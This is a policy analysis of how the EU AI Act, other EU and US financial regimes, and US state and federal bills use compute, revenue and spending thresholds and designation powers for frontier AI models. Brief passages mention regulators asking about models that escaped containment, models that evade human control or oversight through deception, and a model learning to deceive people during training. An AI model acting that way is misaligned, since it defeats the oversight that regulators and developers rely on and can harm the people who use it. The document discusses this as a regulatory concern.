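The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now fine providers and restrict a model's access to the EU market.

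Shortly before this, the EU amended the Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main changes described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) include later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and a ban on apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The amendments appear not to have changed the classification scheme. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no changes to Articles 51 or 52, and the threshold is still 10^25.

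On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, thinks the requests show that the Office now expects companies to have checked for themselves whether they meet the systemic-risk criteria. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it learn of a dangerous model below the numerical threshold.

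The scientific panel's experts took up their appointments in June 2026 and held their second regular meeting on 23 November. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, they contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had escaped containment. Officials asked both companies to list every such case, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result.

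These requests concern whether companies are meeting their duties, and they reveal little about classification because OpenAI and Anthropic both have models well above 10^25. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a designation, a decision on a rebuttal, or a delegated act changing the threshold or the criteria. Rebuttals could have happened in private, since companies submit their arguments confidentially. A designation should eventually become public, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade-secret protection.

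The scheme also depends heavily on companies' own figures. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, The Future Society and other groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their compute use. Heim and co-authors suggested that providers calculate compute in two ways, from their hardware and from the model's size and data, and that officials investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared total. This performance check would also flag developers who are honest but efficient. DeepSeek's recent models, for example, would probably be flagged whether or not the company's figures were right.

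### How serious are the criticisms?

Critics complain that the threshold is too low, that providers can rarely rebut the presumption, and that designation is too slow or too open-ended. How much each complaint matters depends on the rest of the scheme. A low threshold does little harm if ordinary models can easily get an exemption, and the Commission can make up for a high one by quickly designating the dangerous models below it.

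The 10^25 threshold is too low by the Act's own definition. If the top 20 models count as the most advanced, about four-fifths of the models above the threshold at the end of 2028 would not meet that definition, even on Kumar and Manning's lowest forecast.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove many of these, but the gain might not last. If Epoch AI's median projection is right, the number of models above 10^26 will by the start of 2027 exceed the 10 to 20 that Heim's group had in mind. A higher threshold would also leave out more models that deserve attention, perhaps including GPT-5 when it led the field. The experts who recommended 10^26 accepted such gaps partly because the Commission has the power to designate models the threshold misses, but it has not yet shown publicly that it can do this. It would be safer to raise the threshold after the first few designations, or together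 with a benchmark test.

Some critics object to relying on a single number. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, calls the compute thresholds a significant shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a product works. The objection is fair, since a threshold based on training operations favours developers who get their results in other ways. But the alternatives have problems too. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, recommends an optional test based on capabilities but supports compute for now. It argues that the amount of training data is a much worse guide, and that models outgrow benchmarks too quickly for companies to rely on them fully.

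The rules on rebuttal are probably less strict than they look for the models that most deserve an exemption, because a provider whose model is plainly behind the best should be able to show this even under a demanding test. The test is hardest to pass for models close to the frontier, where it makes sense for doubt to count against the provider. The Commission is also right to ignore safeguards at this stage, since it needs the classification to check whether they work.

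Timing is a better reason to complain, because a provider that notifies before training can only forecast what its model will do, and Article 52 does not mention a chance to submit new arguments once the provider has actual results. The Commission could fix this without new legislation by inviting providers to update their arguments after training. Heim's group similarly suggested a short notification before training and fuller ones later. The lack of a procedure for ageing models is harder to fix, though raising the threshold would remove the presumption from many of them at once.

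Designation has been slow to start. The duties began ten months before the panel's experts were appointed, and the unit that would evaluate a candidate model is small. Delay matters because developers such as DeepSeek are only months behind the frontier. If the Commission took six months to designate a model for matching the leaders, several others might match it by then. Delay is worse with open weights, because a developer cannot take back a model that people have downloaded. It can still report incidents and assess risks, but any safeguards it adds will reach only the copies it controls.

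Seven unweighted criteria could let officials justify designating almost any large model, including one from a company they dislike. But the Commission is more constrained than the US Commerce Department was when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June. It has to apply published criteria, and a company can challenge its decision in court. Designation adds duties but does not take a model off the market, though the Commission can restrict the model later if the provider breaks those duties.

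Still, a company just below the line cannot tell from Annex XIII whether it is likely to be designated. The Commission could announce in advance which test results would lead it to consider designation, much as the Annex already gives a figure for reach, 10,000 business users. The Commission would keep its discretion over unusual cases, and most developers below the line would know that they did not need to prepare for designation.

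## What happened when other regulators used thresholds with designation powers?

The AI Act's rebuttal and designation procedures have produced no public decisions yet, but regulators have used similar procedures on online platforms and financial companies for years. Those cases show how often companies rebut a presumption, whether officials designate companies that fall below a threshold, and how long that takes.

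### The Digital Markets Act

The AI Act's procedure most resembles the one in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers. For example, a gatekeeper must let users take their data to a competitor. The DMA defines gatekeepers by a three-part standard and presumes that a company meets each part if it reaches set numerical thresholds.

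| What makes a gatekeeper | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | €7.5 billion in EU turnover in each of the last three years, or a market value of €75 billion in the last year, with the service available in at least three member states |
| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and users | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
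| An entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three years |

A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the European Commission, and it can argue that it is "exceptionally" not a gatekeeper. The Commission has 45 working days to designate the company, accept its argument or open a longer investigation. It can also investigate and designate a company that does not meet the thresholds.

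Companies that contest designation under the EU's Digital Markets Act usually succeed. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the law, counts 15 rebuttal requests by April 2026. Twelve succeeded, seven of them outright and five after an investigation, and the Commission rejected the other three. The investigations into Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service ended in February 2024, and the one into the social network X ended that October.

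Companies chose which services to argue about, so the four-in-five figure doesn't show how often the thresholds were wrong overall. In April 2026 the law covered 23 services, 22 of them because they met the thresholds. Those 22, the 12 exempt services and one that has since left the list make 35 services above the thresholds, of which officials exempted about a third.

### Why Bing escaped and TikTok did not

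Bing had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, but many of them hardly used it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2024) reports that Bing received about 3.3% of clicks on search results between 2020 and 2022, while Google received over 90%. The Commission concluded that businesses could not be relying on Bing much to reach customers. It rejected a proposal to count daily users instead of monthly ones and found no support for several of Microsoft's other arguments, but it still decided not to designate Bing because usage was low. It declined to designate iMessage for a similar reason. The law firm RPC's *EU designates Apple a gatekeeper for iPadOS but not for iMessage* (2024) reports that an investigation showed people and businesses in the EU did not use the service widely or intensively.

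ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had a much harder case to make because TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, nearly three times the threshold. ByteDance argued that its market value came mainly from China and that its EU turnover was low. It also argued that TikTok was a challenger, smaller than Facebook and Instagram, that TikTok's users had accounts on other platforms, and that rivals had copied its main features. The Commission designated the company anyway, and ByteDance challenged the designation in court.

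The General Court's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024) upheld the designation that July. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance (TikTok)* (2024) summarises the reasons. ByteDance's worldwide value, wherever it came from, showed that the company had the money to profit from its European users later. TikTok was a challenger in 2018, but it quickly reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram, and it kept growing after they and YouTube copied it. The judges found some errors in the Commission's assessment but decided that these did not affect the result. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in May 2026.

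The General Court also held that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is wrong, and that raising doubts is not enough. The company's arguments don't have to be numerical, but they must relate directly to what the thresholds stand for. The DMA rules out the argument that a company's conduct makes the market more efficient. The Commission similarly refuses to consider safeguards when it classifies AI models. In both cases, the company is citing a benefit when the question is about size or capability.

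EU judges will probably read the AI Act's rebuttal test in much the same way, because the wording is very similar. If so, a provider whose model passed 10^25 operations but scored far below the leaders could probably avoid designation, as Bing did, while one whose model was somewhat behind but catching up would probably fail, as TikTok did.

Competitors can also contest an exemption. The browser company Opera has sued over the Commission's decision to exempt Edge. Opera could do this because the Commission announces these decisions and publishes edited versions of them. If the Commission accepted an AI company's confidential rebuttal without announcing it, outsiders would not know there was a decision to challenge.

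Facebook Marketplace left the list because Meta changed the product to get below the threshold. Meta removed business users from the service, and the Commission found that fewer than 10,000 remained in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The change was real, and a marketplace without businesses is not a gateway for them, so removing it from the list was consistent with the law's purpose. Meta asked for removal in March 2024 and got it in April 2025, so even an exit based on a count took more than a year.

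### Designation below the DMA's thresholds

The Commission first used this power on iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system. CDE Almería's *Commission designates Apple's iPadOS as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act* reports that iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users, and that its number of ordinary users was just below the threshold and likely to rise. Those figures made this an easy case. The investigation ran from September 2023 to April 2024.

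Cloud computing was a better test because the thresholds did not suit the business. In 2023 the big cloud providers told the Commission that they did not meet them. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, cites reporting that most of their sales come through contracts with whole companies, which makes individual users hard to count. Yet Amazon Web Services has about 28% of the world market and Microsoft's Azure 21%. There is no sign that either company arranged its business to avoid the law. The legislature had chosen a measure that worked for social networks and app stores but poorly for cloud services, much as a compute threshold works for chatbots but misses biology models.

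The European Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025, told the companies its preliminary view the following June, and designated the services on 8 December 2026. The Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* explains that it did so because they are the two largest providers in the EU, have led the market for nearly two decades, and use proprietary technology that makes it hard for customers to leave. The companies have six months to comply. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon will challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google Cloud. Microsoft's objection is a typical complaint about discretion, since a market-share threshold would have settled whether Google, with 14% of the world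 market, qualified.

The Commission's staff consider this combination of numbers and judgment a success because rebuttals remove companies that the thresholds wrongly include and designation adds those they miss. But the staff were reviewing their own institution's work, and the cloud case suggests that designation is slow. If the two companies had led the market for nearly two decades, they were presumably already important gateways in 2023.

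### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) relies much more heavily on a numerical threshold. An online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content. A provider can dispute the count, but it can't avoid these duties by showing that its service is low-risk. The Commission can't designate a smaller service, however risky it is.

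Companies cannot avoid designation by arguing that they pose little risk, so they have challenged how users are counted and the law itself. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own clothes and also lets other sellers use its site. It had about 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 31 million counted, an estimate based on the other sellers' share of sales. In September 2025 the General Court ruled that the Commission could count all 83 million because Zalando could not show which of them had seen other sellers' products.

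Amazon challenged the threshold itself, arguing that online shops do not create the systemic risks the law is meant to address. The General Court rejected this argument in November 2025. It held that legislators could reasonably conclude that very large marketplaces pose such risks, for example by exposing many people to illegal products, and could identify those marketplaces by their number of users.

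Both judgments are encouraging for anyone drafting a compute threshold. EU courts will accept a crude number if the legislature had a sensible reason for it. An AI developer that could not separate the compute that counts toward the threshold from the rest might have to count all of it, under the reasoning in Zalando's case. That could matter for a model as close to the threshold as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

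Officials still faced a difficult classification after ChatGPT passed a clear numerical threshold. In October 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, well over twice the threshold. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine ten months later, on 31 August 2026, and gave it four months to comply, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By then OpenAI's figure was 159.1 million.

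Much of the delay was probably about whether a chatbot is a search engine, which the number of users could not have settled. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the law defines a search engine as a service that can search "in principle, all websites", which ChatGPT could do once it gained web access. They see the designation as evidence that the DSA can cover services that did not exist when legislators drafted it. That is fair, but only because the definition was broad enough for officials to interpret.

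### MetLife and the Financial Stability Oversight Council

Designation has worked less well in US financial law. After the 2008 crisis, in which the insurer AIG nearly collapsed, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The Council could place a nonbank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress could threaten US financial stability. The statute listed about ten factors for the Council to consider, without weights or cut-offs.

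In 2012 the Council published guidance that added a numerical filter for companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also met one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. Companies that passed the filter then went through two more rounds of analysis. The insurer MetLife entered the last round in July 2013, and the Council designated it in December 2014.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, cancelled the designation. She held that the Council had departed from its own guidance, which required it to consider how vulnerable a company was to distress. In MetLife's case, the Council assumed distress and asked how much damage would follow, while denying that it had changed its approach. She also held that the Council should have considered what designation would cost MetLife. Jacob Lew, then Treasury secretary, objected that the ruling imposed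 requirements Congress had never enacted.

The government dropped its appeal in January 2018, under a new administration. The Council had designated only four companies this way, and by October 2018 it had released the other three. One of them, GE Capital, had sold much of its business, so designation may have done some good there.

An AI regulator could easily make the Council's first mistake. Officials may designate a model because of what it could do in the wrong hands without asking how likely that is, which is a much harder question. If they have promised in their own guidance to consider likelihood, a court may hold them to it. Advance guidance would make the EU's designation criteria more predictable, but it would also expose officials to this kind of legal challenge. The guidance would need to leave room for unusual cases, and officials who departed from it would have to say so and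 explain why.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the higher line

The 2010 law that created the Council also subjected banks with $50 billion or more in assets to stricter rules on capital, liquidity and stress testing. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, arguing that the old one burdened regional banks that posed little danger to the financial system. Congress left the Federal Reserve discretion to apply stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

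In 2019 the Federal Reserve used that discretion to set more numerical thresholds, sorting large banks into four categories, mostly by size. The lightest requirements applied to banks that had between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets and no other listed risk factor. Silicon Valley Bank, whose customers were mainly technology companies and their investors, was below $100 billion at the time. It roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and had about $209 billion in assets by the end of 2022. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, and they were about to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank the next morning.

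Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the failure that April. He first blamed the bank's managers for ignoring the risk that rising interest rates would cut the value of its bonds. He also blamed the Fed, whose supervisors had been slow to see how weak the bank was and to make it fix its problems, even though 31 of their findings against it were still open when it failed. Barr concluded that the 2019 rules, and pressure on supervisors to be less demanding and gather more evidence before acting, had made these delays worse.

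The review estimated that under the earlier liquidity rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. This suggests the old threshold would have forced some change, but Barr acknowledged that tougher requirements might not have prevented the failure.

Others thought Barr blamed the rules too much. Randal Quarles, who had held Barr's job when the Federal Reserve relaxed them, denied that the changes had contributed to the bank's failure. Critics of the threshold explanation pointed out that the Federal Reserve's main stress test for 2022 assumed falling interest rates, so the bank might well have passed it. Both men had a stake in the answer, since Quarles was defending his own rules and Barr was criticising his predecessor's.

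The higher threshold probably mattered, but less than the weak supervision. No liquidity rule is designed for a bank that is about to lose more than four-fifths of its deposits in two days. But an earlier shortfall would have been a clear breach that supervisors could not debate for months. They knew about the bank's problems and had the authority to act, but no rule required them to act quickly.

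### What carries over to AI

Rebuttals should succeed at least as often for AI models as they have under the DMA, because compute is a looser proxy for capability than user numbers are for a gatekeeper's power. But the evidence will often be weaker. Microsoft had years of usage data for Bing, which the Commission could check with Google and against independent web statistics, while an AI provider may have only forecasts.

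The time that designation takes is a bigger problem.

| Case | Started | Designated | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok (above the line, DMA) | July 2023 | September 2023 | 2 months |
| ChatGPT (above the line, DSA) | October 2025 | August 2026 | 10 months |
| iPadOS (below the line, DMA) | September 2023 | April 2024 | 8 months |
| Amazon and Microsoft's cloud services (below the line, DMA) | November 2025 | December 2026 | almost 13 months |
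| MetLife (no line, final stage only) | July 2013 | December 2014 | 17 months |

A year's delay is tolerable for a gatekeeper, whose position is by definition entrenched, but much too long for an AI model. The AI Act saves some time by not giving providers the DMA's six months to comply. Even so, an investigation as long as the cloud one would often end after the model had stopped being among the most capable. It would therefore make sense for the Commission to prepare its tests and evidence in advance, and to reuse them when the same developer releases a successor.

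Officials have also rarely used their discretion to designate below a threshold. In more than three years, the Commission has designated three services that did not meet the DMA's thresholds, all from companies it already supervised for other services. It has never used this power to bring in a new company, as it would probably have to do to designate a model from DeepSeek. The DMA also allows lighter duties for a company that is likely to become entrenched soon, but by April 2026 the Commission had not used that option either. A few designations might be enough if few services deserve one, but the Commission's findings about cloud computing suggest that it could have acted sooner.

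This is a reason to be cautious about raising the AI Act's threshold and relying on designation for dangerous models below it, as Heim's group proposed. Congress made a similar change in 2018, when it raised the threshold for banks and gave the Federal Reserve discretion over those below it. The Federal Reserve was much better placed to use that discretion than the AI Office would be, because it already supervised Silicon Valley Bank, received its accounts and had examiners assigned to it. If the EU raises the threshold, it could keep a duty to notify and report basic test results at 10^25, so that officials would at least know which models to consider for designation.

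## What do US laws and bills count, and who may change the number?

In the EU, officials can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. California and New York gave their officials no such explicit power, so a dangerous model below the threshold stays outside those laws until somebody changes the definition. Nearly all US laws and bills start from training compute, and several add the developer's revenue or spending. They disagree much more about who may change the numbers, and in which direction.

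### Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, contained two definitions of the models that worried the government, one of which was a standard. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, it covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control by deception. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition.

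The other definition was the threshold of 10^26 operations. The order required the Commerce Department to write technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and the threshold applied until Commerce had written them. For general-purpose models, the threshold was the only test of whether a developer had to report. Commerce proposed a rule in September 2024 that kept 10^26, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

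California's SB 1047 added a second test to the same number. The May 2024 version covered models that passed 10^26 operations *or* matched the expected performance of a 2024 model of that size, so the second test could only widen coverage. The final version covered models that passed 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train, so the second test could only narrow it. Three hypothetical models from 2028 show the difference, assuming the compute number stays the same.

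| Model | 10^26 alone | May 2024 version ("or") | Final version ("and") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, cost $150 million | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, cost $60 million because chips are cheaper | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| 4 × 10^25 operations, cost $12 million, as good as a 10^26 model of 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The cost floor made no difference in 2024, when any run that large cost more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have set a new compute number, but only the legislature could have changed the floor. If the agency had lowered the compute number to 3 × 10^25, the law still would not have covered the third model, which cost only $12 million. When a model must meet two thresholds, an official who controls only one can narrow the law's coverage as far as they like but can widen it only to models that meet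 the other.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it selected models by size and cost. In his veto message, he argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, and so applied strict requirements to even the most basic functions of a large system.

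The drug-design model MegaSyn shows that the point about small models is valid. But it is a reason to add another trigger, because removing the one for large models would not catch small ones. The performance test that legislators had already dropped would have covered some smaller models, but it measured general performance and so would have missed specialised ones. The complaint about use is weaker for catastrophic risks. If a model learns during training to deceive people, the businesses that use it can do little about it and may be among its victims.

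A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. The two decisions may be consistent, because SB 53 requires much less of developers and so does less harm when it covers a model unnecessarily. But his worry about false security applies equally to SB 53.

### One definition in three states

SB 53 has two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun training one and intends to use that many. Frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also write and follow a safety framework and publish summaries of their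 risk assessments.

Opponents won changes that narrowed much of this before the bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, reports that the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. The legislature also removed foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that cost at least $100 million in compute and passed a similar training threshold, as well as models that developers had distilled from them. According to Maldonado, amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost floor and the distillation provision with California's language, and Illinois's SB 315 matches it. Removing the cost floor widened New York's law, while removing distilled models narrowed it. The narrowing probably matters more for now, because distillation is common and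 runs of 10^26 operations are still expensive.

A shared definition means developers don't have to do three different calculations. It also means that none of the three laws covers an efficient model just below 10^26.

Even with identical wording, officials in California and New York could count the same model's training compute differently. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists questions that a definition of training compute has to answer. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so should the repeated work count twice? Should the count include generating synthetic data, or an experimental technique that did not improve the model? If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute used to run it become training compute? Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on its main run, 1 × 10^25 repeating work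 after a crash and 1.5 × 10^25 generating data. The total is 8 × 10^25 if only the main run counts, which is below the threshold, and 10.5 × 10^25 if everything counts, which is above it.

### What the federal bills count

In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its strictest duties applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft also set a revenue threshold for a company to count as a frontier developer at all.

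The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, replaced this with three tiers. Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. The bill counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier developer** | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report for each new model; report critical safety incidents |
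| **Large** | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register with Commerce |
| **Very large** | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuing assessment |

The printed bill gives the compute threshold as "10✖26" operations, which literally means 260 and would cover every foundation model ever made. This is evidently a typesetting error, since the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives 10²⁶, but Congress should correct it before a vote.

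"AI spending" includes development, training, security and evaluation, and it isn't limited to frontier models. Hiring more safety testers would therefore move a company slightly closer to the next tier, though with thresholds this high it would rarely change which tier the company is in.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill in the U.S. House, would have the Secretary of Commerce decide which models and developers it covers, rather than setting a number itself. The Secretary would have 180 days to write regulations that make these designations and set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Designated developers would have seven days to report certain events, such as a model trying to evade oversight or someone stealing its weights. They would also have to report dangerous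 capabilities, including the ability to help people make biological weapons.

This trigger could reach a small specialised model, which was Newsom's concern. But the Secretary would need to know which models have dangerous capabilities before deciding who must report them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that any trigger of this kind gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous properties, because finding one brings them under the law. The bill reduces this disincentive by barring the government from using the reports to regulate the company that sent them, except to enforce the reporting duty and respond to risks.

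The bill also seems to require the Secretary to designate models by regulation. If each model needed a new regulation, a model could easily fall behind the frontier before its regulation was finished. A sensible Secretary would write one regulation designating every model that meets a threshold, but developers would then have to judge for themselves whether their models met it.

### The argument over 10^25

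The leaked Anthropic draft started a dispute over 10^25 operations, the lower number that the EU uses. In October David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the draft treats models above that number as frontier models and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He raised the objection again on 30 November. He argues that the threshold is about 100 times below the leading models, which he puts at roughly 10^27, and that rich companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

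Sacks is right that 10^25 is far behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model, took about 50 times as much compute to train. But compute was only one of two conditions in the test that Anthropic (2026) proposed in its Advanced AI Framework in June. The framework would cover developers that train models above 10^25 and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would not cover a start-up below both amounts, however large its models were.

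An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). If the bill keeps the framework's company-size condition, Sacks's warning about start-ups is mostly wrong, and the low compute threshold mainly covers rich companies with efficient models. He may still have a point about the longer term, because more companies will pass $500 million in revenue as the industry grows. According to the framework, the compute needed for a dangerous model will likely fall, and a capability threshold might eventually make more sense.

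### Should the law count a company's spending?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and base legal coverage mainly on the company rather than the model. Their sample trigger covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare AI with finance, where products change constantly and regulators supervise whole firms. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve one product at a time because a pill does not usually become riskier after it ships.

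Their best argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might also combine hundreds of small models, each below the compute threshold, into a system more capable than any of them. A law that covers only models above that threshold misses these dangers. A company-based law also doesn't have to define a "new" model, which is difficult when developers constantly modify and combine old ones. It can require the company to report at regular intervals on everything it is doing.

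They also expect the leading companies to change less often than the leading models, so legislators would need to revise the trigger less frequently. Evidence since they wrote supports this, because the same three companies have kept setting the records on Epoch AI's capability index, and each spends far more than $1 billion a year.

One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already see through such arrangements in labour and banking law, and that evasion would be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier. That seems right, provided the drafters define affiliates properly.

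They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models, in which case a spending trigger would miss many of the developers that matter. They concede that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, and suggest that society would have to invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, because new kinds of risk would probably appear there first. This is a fair defence of including a spending trigger in a law, but a poor defence of relying on it alone.

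Measuring spending also takes some judgment. The sample trigger counts research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a broadly capable model, so a company that makes both chatbots and self-driving cars would have some freedom in how it divided its costs. Still, most large companies have audited accounts to start from, and nobody audits training compute in the same way.

The choice of trigger changes which companies a law reaches. Suppose three invented developers have had steady finances for three years.

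| Developer | SB 53's strictest duties | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June framework | $1 billion spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing company: 2 × 10^26 operations, $200 million revenue and $400 million AI spending a year | No | Yes, large tier | No | No |
| Laboratory without revenue: 3 × 10^26 operations, $5 billion AI spending a year | No | Lowest tier only | Yes | Yes |
| Efficient company: 3 × 10^25 operations, $1 billion AI revenue and $2 billion AI spending a year | No | No | Yes | Yes |

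The laboratory is the most worrying gap because California's law and the House bill would give it only their lightest duties. Congress could close the gap by changing "both" to "either" in the FRONTIER Act, perhaps with a higher revenue figure to avoid covering every profitable company with one large model.

Laws can also combine the approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a single model above 10^26 could bring all of a company's risky activities under the law. The FRONTIER Act already does some of this, since the licensed evaluator assesses a very large developer's governance and risk monitoring as well as its models. Ball's own draft statute measures company size differently, using an average of 25 million monthly US users over a year. That would suit risks that grow with the number of users, but it would miss the laboratory in the table, which would have no users.

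### Five ways to change the trigger

Any of these numbers will go out of date, so it matters who can replace them.

| Method | Example | Who decides | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New legislation** | The cost floor in the final SB 1047 | The legislature | Anything |
| **Yearly advice** | SB 53 | The legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice | Anything |
| **One-way increase** | FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary of Commerce | The compute, revenue and spending numbers, upward only |
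| **Adjustable number** | The compute line in the final SB 1047, from 2027 | A state agency | One number, up or down |
| **Free rulemaking** | AI Incident Reporting Act | The Secretary of Commerce | The numbers and what they count |

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators removed that provision to address opponents' objections. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, the first by 1 January 2027.

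The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends periodic reviews and wants the law to name a capable body to make the updates and to give that body the information it needs. California's arrangement is weak on both points because the Department can only advise, and developers send their confidential risk summaries to a different agency, the Office of Emergency Services, which must restrict access to them.

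Legislatures can sometimes act quickly. New York rewrote its definition about three months after Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. She had signed it on the understanding that legislators would amend it. A later change would have to compete with other bills, and companies that benefited from the old number would oppose it.

The FRONTIER Act's goal for setting thresholds may conflict with its limits on changing them. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking account of better algorithms and cheaper hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the Under Secretary is only allowed to raise it.

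A threshold that tracks a fixed level of ability can quickly diverge from one that tracks the frontier. Suppose training becomes 2.5 times more efficient each year and the largest runs grow fivefold each year. After two years, covering every model with the abilities of today's models trained with 10^26 operations would require a threshold of 1.6 × 10^25, while following the frontier would require 2.5 × 10^27, more than 150 times higher. Although the bill describes the first aim, it grants the power to raise the threshold, which the second aim requires.

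There is a reasonable case for the restriction, because it stops an agency from extending its own reach and assures a start-up below 10^26 that no official can bring it under the law. But it makes mistakes hard to undo. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and a dangerous model then appeared at 3 × 10^26, repealing the regulation might restore the old number, since agencies can normally repeal their own rules, but a developer could argue that the Act allows only increases. Even a valid change would be slow, because reviews are required only every two years, the public must have a chance to comment, and a new threshold cannot take effect until at least 180 days after publication.

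### What American courts would allow

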